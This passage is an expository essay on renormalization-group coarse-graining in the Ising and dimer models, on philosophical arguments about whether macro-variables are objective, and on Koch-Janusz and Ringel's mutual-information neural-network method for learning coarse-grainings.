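# Renormalization, machine-learned coarse-graining and the objectivity of macroscopic variables

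## Coarse-graining and the renormalization group

The renormalization group (RG) is a set of methods in theoretical physics for working out how the description of a system changes with scale. Physicists developed it first in quantum field theory, in the 1950s, and then for phase transitions such as boiling, where Kenneth Wilson gave it its modern form in papers published in 1971 and 1972. It is best known for explaining why a few large-scale quantities are often enough to describe a system with an enormous number of parts. A theory of ocean waves, for example, uses the density, pressure and velocity of the water and leaves out the molecules. Wilson remarked in *Problems in physics with many scales of length* that such a theory would be far beyond the means of twentieth-century science if it had to specify the motion of every molecule.

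A micro-variable is a variable in the detailed description of a system, such as the position of one molecule. A macro-variable is a function of many micro-variables that describes the system at a larger scale, such as the density of a cubic millimetre of water. A coarse-graining is a map, deterministic or random, from micro-variables to fewer macro-variables.

Physicists long chose their coarse-grainings by hand. Since 2017, neural networks have learned some from raw samples of a system, and in several cases they have arrived at variables that physicists already used. This renews the old question of whether a system's macro-variables are determined by the system itself or by whoever studies it. Any answer depends on how the renormalization group works, which is usually illustrated with a toy model of a magnet.

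### The Ising model and its critical point

The Ising model is a lattice of spins, each either up (+1) or down (−1). A pair of neighbouring spins has energy −J if the two agree and +J if they differ. At temperature T, a configuration occurs with probability proportional to exp(K Σ SᵢSⱼ), where the sum runs over neighbouring pairs, K = J/kT and k is Boltzmann's constant. K is therefore the strength of the coupling relative to the thermal energy kT. At K = 0 each spin is independently up or down with equal probability, and at large K nearly all neighbours agree.

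In two or more dimensions, the model has a sharp transition, which occurs at K = ½ ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.44 on a square lattice. When K is smaller than this (a hot magnet), up and down spins balance and the average spin, called the magnetization, is zero. When K is larger, most spins across the lattice point the same way. The magnetization is therefore an order parameter, a macro-variable that is zero in one phase of matter and nonzero in another.

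The correlation length ξ is the distance over which the direction of one spin helps predict the directions of others. Away from the transition, ξ is finite and correlations decay with distance r roughly as exp(−r/ξ). At the transition, ξ becomes infinite, which makes the transition a critical point. Wilson's Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982), describes the same behavior in water. At about 218 atmospheres and 647 kelvin, liquid water and steam reach the same density, and the fluid contains bubbles and drops of every size, from visible to atomic, nested inside one another. Those about a micron across scatter light strongly, so the fluid turns milky.

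Critical points were hard to explain because fluctuations occur there on all scales at once, so a single round of averaging is not enough. Lev Landau's older theory averaged over fluctuations on the atomic scale and treated what was left as smooth. It predicted that the magnetization just below the critical temperature T_c varies as (T_c − T)^(1/2), but the exponent measured in three-dimensional magnets is near 1/3. It also predicted that the correlation length ξ grows as (T − T_c)^(−1/2), but the measured exponent is near −2/3.

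### One step of the renormalization group

In 1966 Leo Kadanoff proposed averaging in small steps. In Wilson's account, a block of 2×2×2 atoms near the critical point should act like a single magnetic moment, and these block moments should interact with their neighbours much as the atoms do. The lattice of blocks is then another Ising model with a different effective temperature and magnetic field.

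An RG step in this style groups the spins into blocks and gives each block a new variable, sums over all the micro-variables compatible with given values of the new ones, and rescales lengths so that neighbouring blocks are again one unit apart. The new variable is often a block spin set by majority rule, up if most of the spins in the block are up. Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory*, write the general case as a conditional probability P(X′|X) of the new variables X′ given the old ones X. The coarse system then has probabilities P(X′) = Σ P(X′|X) P(X), summed over X. The logarithm of P(X′) gives the new energy function and, from it, the new couplings.

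(The "group" in the name is a mistake, incidentally. Every transformation in a mathematical group has an inverse, and the Oxford lecture notes *An overview of the renormalization "group"* point out that an RG step has none, since many detailed configurations end up as the same coarse one.)

One dimension allows an exact calculation. Take a chain of spins and keep every second one, a coarse-graining that physicists call decimation. Singh and Singh (2024), in *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains*, go through it for three neighbours S₁, S₂, S₃, of which S₂ has to go. Summing over its two values gives

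exp(K(S₁ + S₃)) + exp(−K(S₁ + S₃)).

If S₁ and S₃ agree, this equals 2 cosh 2K. If they differ, it equals 2. The remaining pair must therefore have a direct coupling K′ that reproduces these two weights. Writing the weight as A exp(K′S₁S₃), with A a constant, yields A exp(K′) = 2 cosh 2K and A exp(−K′) = 2. Dividing one by the other gives exp(2K′) = cosh 2K, or

K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K.

The form of the model has survived exactly, and all that changed is one number. Start at K = 1. Then cosh 2 ≈ 3.76, half its logarithm is 0.66, and a second step takes 0.66 to 0.35. The next few steps look like this:

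| Steps taken | Original spacings between kept neighbours | Coupling K | Correlation of kept neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.013 | 0.013 |

The last column is tanh K, which in a chain is the average product of two neighbouring spins. The recursion can also be written tanh K′ = (tanh K)². Since tanh K is below 1 for any finite K, repeated squaring drives it to zero, so at large enough scales every chain above absolute zero behaves like a row of independent spins. This is how the RG explains why the one-dimensional Ising model has no phase transition. Very cold chains take more steps to reach this limit. At large K each step reduces the coupling by about ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35, so a chain that starts at K = 10 needs about 26 steps, and hence a scale of some 67 million spins, to come down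 to K = 1.

This exactness is limited to one dimension. On a square lattice, a step of this kind creates couplings that the original model did not have, between more distant spins and among groups of four spins. How much these couplings proliferate depends on the choice of coarse-graining.

### Fixed points and relevant operators

In general, a model has many couplings, and an RG step maps the list **K** to a new list **K**′ = R(**K**). A fixed point is a list **K**\* that the step leaves unchanged. The chain has only two fixed points, K = 0 (complete disorder) and K = ∞ (complete order).

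Each renormalization step divides the correlation length, measured in lattice units, by the rescaling factor b. The step leaves a fixed point unchanged, so the correlation length there must be either zero or infinite. A fixed point with infinite correlation length describes a critical point. The two-dimensional Ising model has one between its ordered and disordered phases. Only a system at exactly the critical temperature flows into this fixed point, while slightly colder systems flow toward order and slightly hotter ones toward disorder.

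What happens close to such a point determines nearly everything else. Efrati, Wang and colleagues (2013), in *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* (Kadanoff was one of the colleagues), expand the energy function around the fixed point as a sum of terms, each a small coupling times some quantity summed over the lattice. With the right choice of combinations, one RG step multiplies each small coupling by its own factor bʸ. The quantities that go with these couplings are called operators, and the exponent is

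y = d − Δ,

where d is the number of spatial dimensions and Δ is the operator's scaling dimension. The scaling dimension states how fast the operator's correlations fall off at the critical point: between two places a distance r apart they go as r to the power −2Δ. The formula for y has a simple reading. Fluctuations of the operator, averaged over a block of width b, shrink as b to the power −Δ, but the block contains bᵈ sites, and the two effects multiply.

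If y is positive (Δ below d), the coupling grows at each step and the operator is called relevant; if y is negative, the coupling shrinks and the operator is called irrelevant. At y = 0 the operator is marginal, and a finer calculation is needed to determine how the coupling changes. These terms are technical, and an operator that is irrelevant in this sense may be exactly what a materials scientist wants to know about.

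Δ and y are known exactly for the two-dimensional Ising model. The magnetization has Δ = 1/8, so y = 15/8. The energy density, which measures how closely neighbouring spins align, has Δ = 1 and y = 1. When distance increases sixteenfold, magnetization correlations fall by half and energy correlations fall by a factor of 256. The corresponding couplings are the external magnetic field and the distance from the critical temperature. Doubling the scale multiplies the field by 2 to the power 15/8, about 3.7, and the temperature deviation by 2. After ten doublings, a field of one millionth has grown to roughly 0.44, where the small-coupling approximation starts to fail. An operator with Δ = 3 would have y = −1, and ten doublings would reduce its coupling to about a thousandth of its original value.

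Measurable exponents can be calculated from y. If the temperature differs from its critical value by t, a renormalization step that rescales lengths by a factor b changes the difference to bʸt and divides the correlation length in lattice units by b, so ξ(t) = b ξ(bʸt). The only power law that satisfies this is ξ ∝ t^(−1/y). For the two-dimensional Ising model, y = 1 and the exponent is −1, which matches the exact solution Lars Onsager published in 1944. Landau's theory gives −1/2.

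### Universality

Most of the operators one could write down for a magnet are irrelevant. A real material has microscopic details such as couplings between second and third neighbours, its crystal structure, and impurities that average out. These change where the flow starts, but it still ends at the same fixed point as long as the system, once its temperature and field are tuned, remains in the region that flows there. The fixed point alone determines the exponents. Universality is the fact that systems with different microscopic details share the same large-scale behaviour, and the Scholarpedia article *Critical Phenomena* accordingly defines a universality class as the basin of attraction of a fixed point.

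Universality is observed in experiments as well as predicted by theory. Wilson notes that liquid–gas, magnetic and alloy transitions show the same critical exponents, which a common fixed point explains. According to Efrati and colleagues, a system's universality class depends mostly on its dimension and symmetry. Flipping every spin leaves a magnet's energy unchanged, and a fluid near its critical point is approximately symmetric in the same way when dense and thin regions are exchanged. A model with two-valued spins on a grid can therefore give the critical exponents of boiling water, even though water has neither.

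The claim does not extend to the critical temperature, which depends on microscopic detail. The Ising model on a triangular lattice has the same exponents, but its transition is at K ≈ 0.27 instead of 0.44. *There's Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Goldenfeld, 2023) gives an example from superconductivity. The theory of Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer replaces the complicated attraction between electrons in a metal with a single constant, and it correctly describes the nature of the superconducting state. To calculate the transition temperature of a particular metal, physicists had to put the details of its vibrations back in. So microscopic detail is dispensable for some questions, mainly about which phases exist and how large-scale quantities behave near the transitions between them.

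Within those limits, universality changes what counts as an explanation. Goldenfeld quotes the physicist Michael Fisher, who doubted that deriving the Ising model from quantum mechanics would be a great success, asking "for which physical system would one be 'deriving' it?" The model applies to magnets, fluids and alloys alike. In *Renormalization for Philosophers*, Butterfield and Bouatta (2014) make a related point about particle physics, where the RG explains a feature of a whole class of theories at once by following a flow on the space of theories.

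### Mutual information

The correlation between two spins is one measure of how strongly two parts of a system depend on each other. But it requires knowing in advance which quantities to correlate, and it misses some kinds of dependence. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and y = x², the correlation between x and y is zero even though x determines y.

Mutual information, which comes from the theory of communication, has neither defect. It is the amount by which knowing one random variable reduces uncertainty about another:

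I(X:Y) = Σ P(x,y) log [P(x,y) / (P(x)P(y))],

summed over all pairs of values. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and with natural logarithms the nat. The ratio inside the logarithm compares how often two values occur together with how often they would if the variables were independent. For independent variables every ratio is 1 and the sum is zero.

If X is a fair coin flip and Y is a copy of it, they share one bit of information. Now let X and Y be neighbouring spins in the chain at K = 1. Their correlation of 0.76 means that they agree 88% of the time, so up–up and down–down each have probability 0.44 and the two mixed cases each have probability 0.06. If the spins were independent, each of the four cases would have probability 0.25. Their mutual information is therefore 0.88 × log₂(0.44/0.25) + 0.12 × log₂(0.06/0.25) ≈ 0.47 bits. Spins two apart share 0.26 bits, and spins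 eight apart share less than 0.01.

A macro-variable computed from a block of spins shares at most as much information with the rest of the system as the block does, because processing cannot create mutual information. Different coarse-grainings lose different amounts of this information.

### Who picks the macro-variables?

All the calculations above began from a coarse-graining chosen in advance. Even for the simple chain, keeping every second spin was one option among many. Nelson and Fisher (1975), in *Soluble Renormalization Groups and Scaling Fields for Low-Dimensional Ising Systems*, constructed a continuous range of distinct, exact renormalization groups for one-dimensional Ising systems. The exponents should be the same whichever coarse-graining is used. Efrati and colleagues expect them to be a robust description of a critical point because they do not depend on the variables chosen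 to describe the system.

The objectivity of the macro-variables themselves is less secure. A poor choice gives a coarse system whose energy function gains new couplings at every step, until it becomes unmanageable. Lenggenhager and colleagues observe that no single transformation works for every system, so each must be designed for the problem at hand. This is easy for a magnet, since a block of spins clearly resembles one big spin. For strongly interacting systems, Koch-Janusz and Ringel (2017), in *Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group*, call identifying the right variables a challenging conceptual step, which may take a sequence of mathematical mappings to a better-understood model. For decades physicists relied on intuition for this step. When their intuition was good, they may have found either one workable description among many or the one determined by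 the system itself.

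## The argument that macro-variables are objective

At any moment, a magnet has a definite magnetization that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks. It also has a definite average spin over the sites with prime-numbered coordinates, a quantity physicists have no use for. A system fixes the value of every function of its micro-variables, so all these functions are objective in this sense. It is harder to say whether the system also fixes which of them belong in a large-scale description of it, and the answer depends on what counts as objective.

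### Four senses of "objective"

A result can be objective in at least four ways:

- It is *shared* if every observer arrives at it.
- It is *robust* if every reasonable method leads to it.
- It is *question-relative* if the system fixes it once someone has asked a definite question.
- It is *unconditional* if the system fixes it with no question given, so that the system also settles what to ask.

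Many people can reach the same result even if it is not robust to a change of method. People all over the northern hemisphere see the seven stars of the Plough as a group, but astronomers who group stars by their motion through space exclude the two at the ends.

The standard example of robustness is Jean Perrin's work on molecules, which *Scientific Realism Made Effective* (Porter Williams, 2019) retells. In the early twentieth century, Perrin used several different kinds of experiment to find Avogadro's number, which is the number of molecules in a sample whose mass in grams equals the substance's molecular mass. The results agreed, and Perrin concluded that molecules exist. Avogadro's number is robust but not unconditional, because its size (about 6 × 10²³) depends on the gram. If the definition used pounds instead, all of Perrin's methods would give about 2.7 × 10²⁶.

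The Ising model gives a simple example of question-relative objectivity. Suppose we want the single bit, computed from a block of nine spins, that carries the most information about spins far away. The model's probabilities determine which bit that is, and majority rule is a reasonable first guess. If we instead want the bit that carries the most information about the spin in the block's top left corner, the answer is that spin itself. The model's probabilities determine both answers, but nothing in the model favours one question over the other.

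Unconditional objectivity is harder to illustrate, but conserved quantities come close. The total energy of an isolated system stays constant whether or not anyone asks which quantities are conserved. Its value still depends on the observer's frame of reference, just as a parked car has no kinetic energy relative to someone standing beside it but a good deal relative to a passenger on a passing train.

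### The argument step by step

The neural-network results suggest an argument that the system fixes the choice of variables as well as their values. The algorithm in question compresses a small block of a system while keeping as much as it can of the information that the block shares with distant parts. The argument then goes:

- P1. The algorithm receives only samples of the system.
- P2. What it learns coincides with the relevant operators.
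- P3. The system fixes which operators are relevant, and nobody's choices or interests do.
- C1. So the system fixes its macro-variables.
- P4. The variables that people's values concern are macro-variables of the same sort.
- C2. So the system fixes those variables too.

P1 is meant to exclude the physicists' expectations. By itself, it supports only shared objectivity, meaning that two laboratories with the same samples and the same program should learn the same variables, up to statistical error. It cannot support unconditional objectivity, because somebody chose the program's objective function, and in doing so already chose what question to ask about the system.

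P2 relies on robustness. Theorists find the relevant operators by calculating how couplings change under the RG, and the network finds its variables by compressing samples. If the two results agree, their agreement is the same kind of evidence as Perrin's. Its strength depends on how independent the two methods are. Both select variables by their long-distance behavior, so agreement between them cannot show that this is the right criterion.

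The argument depends mainly on P3, which has a strong and a weak reading. On the weak reading, the system fixes which operators are relevant once someone has asked what governs behaviour at large distances. This is very well established for models such as the two-dimensional Ising model, whose magnetization has scaling dimension 1/8 no matter who does the calculation or why. The strong reading, which fits P3's unconditional wording, also requires the system to single out large distances as the ones that count. Critics who call coarse-graining anthropocentric deny that it does.

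C1 can be no stronger than the version of P3 that supports it. C1 is also broader than its premises, because "relevant operator" has an exact meaning near a fixed point of the RG, while "macro-variable" covers any large-scale summary of any system. Someone could therefore accept P1 to P3 for magnets at their critical points without accepting C1 for other systems.

The senses are easiest to confuse in the step to C2. If C1 holds only relative to the question of what carries information over long distances, it extends to health, money or friendship only if those variables answer the same question. P4 must then include the claim that they do, which is in effect part of the natural abstraction hypothesis. The alternative is to defend C1 in the unconditional sense. An argument that proves C1 in the question-relative sense but infers C2 from C1 in the unconditional sense is invalid.

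### Real patterns

Philosophers defended claims similar to C1 well before any neural network learned a coarse-graining. Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) tied the reality of a pattern to data compression. A picture's bit map describes it by listing every dot. For Dennett, the picture contains a real pattern if some description of it is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anybody can devise that description.

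The website Geometry Matters illustrates the idea with six pictures of a checkerboard, each 65 kilobytes uncompressed. The cleanest compresses to 1 kilobyte. As the noise increases, the compressed files grow to 19, 30, 46 and 58 kilobytes, and the noisiest picture does not shrink at all. So a picture can be more or less patterned, and how patterned it is does not depend on who is looking.

That makes patterns objective in the shared sense but not unique, and C1 requires something close to uniqueness if the system is to fix *its* macro-variables. One can compress a photograph of a crowd by describing it face by face or as patches of colour. The philosopher James McAllister raised a similar difficulty for James Bogen and James Woodward, who held that patterns in data are evidence of a fairly small number of stable phenomena in the world. McAllister pointed out that empirical data exhibit many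 patterns, and that Bogen and Woodward had no coherent way to tell which of them are evidence of a phenomenon.

In a 2007 book, James Ladyman and Don Ross made Dennett's test stricter. Ladyman and Lorenzetti quote the 2007 definition in *Effective Ontic Structural Realism*. A real pattern must still allow a more compact description of the data than the bit map. It must also be projectible, meaning that it supports predictions about cases beyond those already observed, from at least one physically possible perspective. Finally, it must capture some aspect of the data that nobody can track from that perspective without it. This last condition rules out many redundant redescriptions. For example, a summary that compresses the spins of a magnet but adds nothing to what the magnetization already predicts is not a further real pattern.

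Ladyman and Ross combine this with the scale relativity of ontology, their view that claims about what exists hold relative to a scale of measurement. On this view, mountains exist at the scale of kilometres but not at the quantum scale. The philosopher Juha Saatsi argued that a generous realism about limited theories leads to contradiction. Newton's theory contains a gravitational force and Einstein's does not, yet both work in their own domains. Ladyman and Lorenzetti reply that the two theories describe different scales, so accepting both is consistent.

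This amounts to a question-relative form of C1, with the scale serving as the question. Ladyman and Ross insist that the scales themselves are mind-independent, which seems right, since length scales don't depend on anyone's interests. But their view treats all scales equally, so it gives no reason to prefer the scale at which the magnetization is useful to the scale of single spins. And because a pattern needs only one possible perspective to count as real, their view also allows several sets of real patterns at the same scale.

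### Effective realism

Philosophers of particle physics offer a more specific defence that uses the RG directly. Scientific realists hold that successful theories succeed because they get something right about the world, including its unobservable parts. But many successful theories of the past turned out to be false, so most realists believe only those parts of a theory that account for its success. These parts are hard to identify in advance. Newton could not have known which parts of his theory of gravity would survive Einstein.

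James Fraser (2018), in *Renormalization and the Formulation of Scientific Realism*, argues that the RG makes this possible in quantum field theory, the framework of modern particle physics. The fields vary only over distances longer than some cutoff, which corresponds to the lattice spacing, and each RG step moves the cutoff to longer distances. (In particle physics a short distance corresponds to a high energy, so the cutoff is also a maximum energy.) The simplest field, which has a single number φ at each point, allows infinitely many interaction terms: φ⁴, φ⁶, φ⁸ and so on. Particle physics has its own version of universality. Joseph Polchinski showed in 1984 that, when the couplings are small, all such theories flow toward a surface with two coordinates, a mass and the strength of the φ⁴ term.

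Fraser takes two lessons from it. The first is that a theory's success is no reason to believe its short-distance details, because physicists can change them without affecting what colliders measure, at energies around 10¹³ electronvolts. The second is that we should already believe what the theory says about correlations over distances much longer than the cutoff, even before anyone knows what the next theory looks like. Changing these correlations would ruin the predictions, and unknown physics at very short distances barely affects them.

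Williams, who defends a closely related view, borrows a test from the philosopher William Wimsatt: we should believe in whatever is accessible "in a variety of independent ways". One example of what the test excludes comes from calculations with quarks, in which physicists often replace continuous spacetime with a lattice of points. A theorem implies that a lattice theory meant to describe one fermion (the class of particles that includes quarks and electrons) describes sixteen. Everyone who repeats the simple construction gets sixteen, but the result is not robust, because more careful constructions confine the fifteen extra fermions to a term that shrinks with the lattice spacing. The extras also look different in each construction, while the intended fermion stays the same. Williams concludes that there is one fermion and that the other fifteen are artefacts.

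A feature can also pass the test when the microscopic description lacks it. A square or cubic lattice looks the same only after rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, which violates the symmetries of special relativity. Williams considers a lattice with a spacing of 10⁻³⁵ metres. At 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the size of a proton, the terms that violate these symmetries have shrunk by a factor of at least 10²⁰. Full rotational symmetry is then a feature of the world at that scale, even if the lattice is real.

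Williams also agrees with Ladyman and Ross that what exists depends on scale. The strong force prevents quarks from being pulled more than about 10⁻¹⁵ metres apart, so physicists have to talk about protons to explain how two protons scatter. A list of fundamental particles that left protons out would be useless to them.

Together, Fraser and Williams supply a way to choose among patterns, which Dennett's criterion lacked. They support C1 in the robust sense, for a given range of scales. Their critics have mostly challenged the phrase "every reasonable method" and the range of theories for which anyone has checked the claim.

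### Robust across which theories?

Laura Ruetsche (2018), in *Renormalization Group Realism*, argues that the strategy only makes the sceptic's worry "retreat a level". Fraser, in *Towards a Realist View of Quantum Field Theory*, sets out the objection fairly. The proof that short-distance details stop mattering at large scales covers only the theories in the space on which the RG acts. The theory that eventually replaces today's particle physics may lie outside that space, because physicists expect quantum field theory itself to fail where quantum effects of gravity become strong. The objection is stronger if, as Kyle Stanford argues, scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine the theories that replaced their own, because then the next theory probably will lie outside the space.

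Fraser concedes that the RG cannot defeat this scepticism on its own, but offers some partial replies. One appeals to Steven Weinberg's "folk theorem", which says that any theory satisfying a few general principles must look like a quantum field theory at low energies. But those principles are findings of current science, so a determined sceptic will doubt them too. Another reply is that physicists can now calculate, as Maxwell could not, how a change in a theory at one scale affects its behaviour at another, which puts them in a better position to judge what will last. Fraser also distinguishes stating what a realist should believe from defending realism against every opponent, and claims to have done only the first.

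Ruetsche's objection is correct as far as it goes, because a proof about a set of theories covers only the theories in that set. But it does less damage to C1 than to realism about particle physics. In a lattice model, the microscopic physics is specified in advance, and for real magnets and fluids, the measured exponents support universality. The restriction still applies to magnets, since the exponents change if the couplings between spins fall off slowly enough with distance. The claim that microscopic details do not matter therefore covers only certain kinds of detail, chiefly those of short-range interactions with a given symmetry.

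Ruetsche also objects that effective realism may not be realism at all. Long-distance correlations are closely tied to the scattering rates that detectors record, so an empiricist, who believes only what a theory implies about observable things, could accept nearly everything Fraser recommends. Ladyman and Lorenzetti respond by adding the metaphysical claim that the features that survive the RG flow represent real structure in the world, including facts about what is and isn't possible. That claim does not follow from the RG. The dispute matters little for C1, because magnetization and density are measurable and the empiricist already believes in them.

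### Which methods are reasonable?

Dougherty's *Effective and selective realisms* gives a case in which apparently reasonable methods disagree. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, makes predictions that are correct to about one part in ten billion, so realists should want their view to cover it. Effective realists usually explain their view with a plain cutoff that discards everything above some energy Λ. But quantum electrodynamics describes light with a field of four components, though a photon has only two polarizations, and it needs a condition called the Ward–Takahashi identity to keep the extra components from affecting the probabilities. A plain cutoff breaks this identity by a term proportional to Λ², and the probabilities of the possible outcomes no longer add up to one. This happens at every energy, including the low energies where the theory was supposed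 to be reliable.

Physicists avoid the problem by regularizing the infinities in other ways, such as treating the number of spacetime dimensions as a continuous variable. But then, in Dougherty's words, "different regularization schemes lead to different physics", so the choice between them cannot be a matter of convenience.

Dougherty wants effective realists to explain why they would not defend the plain cutoff. The argument is not meant to refute them, since none of them would defend it. Dougherty describes two kinds of answer. A conservative effective realist takes the mathematics literally first and decides what to believe afterwards. Mathematically different fields can represent the same physical state of light, and some of them contain high-energy components that others lack, so it makes no sense to keep only the low-energy states. This rules out the plain cutoff, but the conservative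 then needs a reformulated theory that nobody has yet written. A radical effective realist looks at how physicists use the mathematics before deciding what it means. In practice, physicists add a structure that records which fields are equivalent, and they can apply the cutoff to that structure along with the field. The consistency condition then holds at one scale exactly when it holds at all of them, and the usual account of scales still works. Dougherty prefers the radical answer but admits that interpreting case by case may not give unique results.

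C1 has the same weakness. If a defender may call a method unreasonable because it gives the wrong variables, robustness is guaranteed and so is not evidence of objectivity. The defender needs to state a rule for excluding methods without already knowing which variables are right. In quantum electrodynamics, the requirement that probabilities add up to one is such a rule. For spins, one can at least exclude a coarse-graining that sets every block spin by tossing a coin, because it destroys all information about the system. It is less clear whether such rules exclude enough methods. *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* (Adlam, 2024) quotes Butterfield and Bouatta's remark that the "exact definition of the flow is up to the theorist" and varies with the theorist's purposes.

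### Does irrelevance depend on a choice of units?

Ruetsche (2025), in *A Problem of Scale*, aims closer to P3 itself. Take the φ⁶ term again. In four dimensions, at weak coupling, it has scaling dimension 6, so y = 4 − 6 = −2 and the term is irrelevant. Its coupling g has the units of one over energy squared. To compare it with other couplings, physicists make it a pure number by multiplying by the square of the cutoff:

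g̃ = Λ²g.

Lowering the cutoff by a factor of a thousand leaves g unchanged to a first approximation, but reduces g̃ to a millionth of its earlier value. All of the shrinkage comes from the factor Λ², which was chosen for convenience. Multiplying by the square of the original high cutoff instead would also have removed the units, and g̃ would not have shrunk. Ruetsche grants that the moving cutoff is useful in condensed matter physics, where it helps to locate fixed points and calculate critical exponents. The doubt is whether it explains anything about effective theories of particles.

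A defender of P3 can reply by pointing to measurable effects. At low energies E, the influence of the φ⁶ term on scattering, relative to that of the φ⁴ term, scales as gE². If g is of the order of one over the square of the original cutoff, then at a thousandth of the cutoff energy this ratio is about a million times smaller than at the cutoff, whatever the units. The argument is simpler for a magnet, because an experimenter can get the scaling dimension from the measured correlations without rescaling anything.

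Ruetsche also argues that the RG explanation proves too much. It leads one to expect that only renormalizable terms (the relevant and marginal ones) will appear in low-energy theories, yet Enrico Fermi's theory of beta decay, a standard example of an effective theory, depends on a non-renormalizable one. One can reply that an irrelevant coupling becomes weak but does not vanish, and that physicists notice this one because no stronger interaction turns a neutron into a proton. But this reply creates a problem for the strong reading of P3, because a nuclear physicist who studies beta decay cares about an irrelevant operator, and the RG gives no reason to call that a mistake.

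In *Pragmatism, Perennialism, and the Physics of Ignorance*, Ruetsche concludes more generally that the content of a physical theory depends on the way the world is and on people's aims in using it. This contradicts C1 in the unconditional sense, but someone who holds C1 in the question-relative sense can accept it, because people's aims enter through their choice of question.

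## How a neural network learns a coarse-graining

In 2017, Koch-Janusz and Ringel introduced the algorithm behind premises P1 and P2. It calculates what matters at long distances by maximizing a single number.

### The quantity to maximize

The calculation divides a system into three regions. The block V is a small patch, such as 2×2 spins. Around it lies the buffer B, a shell of spins that the calculation leaves out, and everything beyond the buffer is the environment E. A coarse variable H, often a single bit, summarizes the block according to a conditional probability P(H|V). The task is to

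choose P(H|V) so that I(H:E) is as large as possible.

The real-space mutual information (RSMI), I(H:E), measures how much information the coarse-grained variable H carries about the distant environment E. H has to be smaller than the block V, since otherwise copying all of V would always maximize the RSMI. With that limit, the task is a form of the information bottleneck, which compresses one variable, here V, while keeping as much information as possible about a second, chosen variable, here E.

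The buffer is there because neighbouring spins share a lot of information for purely local reasons. Widening it removes correlations that die out over short distances, as repeated steps do in an ordinary RG calculation. Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information*, advise making it wide enough that the second most relevant operator's correlations fall below the sampling noise, but not so wide that the leading operator's do too. A buffer of a dozen sites is often enough.

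A toy case shows what the objective selects. Suppose that a block holds two fair random bits, a and b. A bit far away copies a, but with errors 10% of the time, and nothing far away depends on b. The formula for mutual information gives 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits shared between a and the distant bit. Some possible one-bit summaries compare as follows:

| Choice of H | Bits shared with the distant bit |
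| --- | --- |
| a | 0.53 |
| b | 0 |
| 1 if a and b are both 1, otherwise 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 if a and b differ, otherwise 0 | 0 |

So the best H is a. An algorithm that only had to describe the block could pick either a or b, because each makes up half of the block's two bits. The buffer matters too, because without it a spin right beside the block would count as environment. If that spin copied b without error, b would share a full bit with it and would be a better choice than a.

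Discarding b loses no long-distance information. The step is also statistically reversible, because replacing b with a fresh coin toss restores the joint probabilities of all three bits. *Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (2026) requires every coarse-graining step to preserve all the information that a region shares with the rest of the system, which is equivalent to the existence of a local operation that undoes the step. RSMI is less strict, since one bit can rarely preserve all of that information.

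In the one-dimensional Ising chain, the best one-bit summary of a long block is a copy of one end spin, which is decimation, the exact coarse-graining from the first section. Koch-Janusz and Ringel compared it with two alternatives: the majority of the two end spins (chosen at random if they disagree) and the majority of all the spins. Decimation keeps about twice as much information as the two-end majority because the information carried by a weak correlation is proportional to its square. The two-end majority has half the correlation with each side of the block, so it gets a quarter of the information from each side, or half in total. The majority of all the spins keeps the least, and its share goes to zero as the block grows.

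### The algorithm of 2017

I(H:E) is hard to compute directly because there are too many configurations to list. Koch-Janusz and Ringel used a window three times as wide as the block. Even for a 2×2 block, the window contains 36 spins and has about 69 billion configurations.

They approximated the probabilities with restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine is a small neural network that resembles a magnet. It has a layer of visible units, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units. Every visible unit has an adjustable coupling, or weight, to every hidden unit, and a joint configuration has probability proportional to exp(−energy). The algorithm uses three of them:

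- One learns P(V,E), the joint probabilities of block and environment, from the samples.
- One learns P(V), the probabilities of the block alone.
- One defines P(H|V). Its visible units are the block's spins and its hidden unit is H, which is more likely to be on when a weighted sum of the spins is large.

The program first trains the machines for P(V,E) and P(V), then holds them fixed. It estimates how a small change in each weight of P(H|V) would affect an approximation to the mutual information, adjusts the weights to increase it, and repeats. The approximation replaces the logarithm of an average with the average of a logarithm. To take an RG step, the program tiles the lattice with blocks and draws a value of H for each. This gives new samples with half as many spins on each side, and the program retrains all three machines on them.

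For a 2×2 block of Ising spins with one hidden unit, the four weights came out equal. H then follows the block's magnetization, so the network had learned Kadanoff's block spin. With four hidden units, each unit copied a different spin, as expected when there are enough units to represent every spin. In 4×4 and 6×6 blocks, the weights were concentrated on the boundary. Interior spins affect the outside only through the boundary spins, so a majority vote over the whole block gives the interior too much weight.

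Koch-Janusz and Ringel then took up to four RG steps, from a 128×128 lattice down to 16×16. Lattices that started slightly colder than the critical point became colder with each step, and those that started hotter became hotter. They used this to locate the critical temperature to within 1%. They calculated the exponent ν, defined by ξ ∝ t^(−ν), so that ν = 1/y, from how fast the temperatures moved apart. Their estimate was 1.0 ± 0.15, and the exact value is 1. The estimate is a rough measurement of ν, but it is precise enough to exclude the value of ½ from Landau's theory.

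### Dimers and electric fields

The Ising model is a fairly easy test, because its large-scale variable looks like one of its spins. In the dimer model, the large-scale variable has little in common with the individual dimers. Each dimer covers one edge of a square lattice, and every vertex must touch exactly one dimer. In the simplest version, all arrangements that obey this rule are equally likely.

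Theorists had shown that this model behaves at large scales like an electric field. In this description, the vertices alternate between black and white, each dimer is an arrow of strength 3 from black to white, and each empty edge is an arrow of strength 1 from white to black. Every vertex touches one dimer and three empty edges, so the flow in equals the flow out, which is Gauss's law for a field without charges. The arrows cancel on average if the dimers lie in aligned columns, but produce a net field if the dimers are staggered like the bricks in a wall.

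Koch-Janusz and Ringel gave the algorithm samples of dimers but no information about arrows or colours. With an 8×8 patch and two hidden units, the weights formed the staggered patterns that measure the electric field, one for its vertical component and one for the sum of both components.

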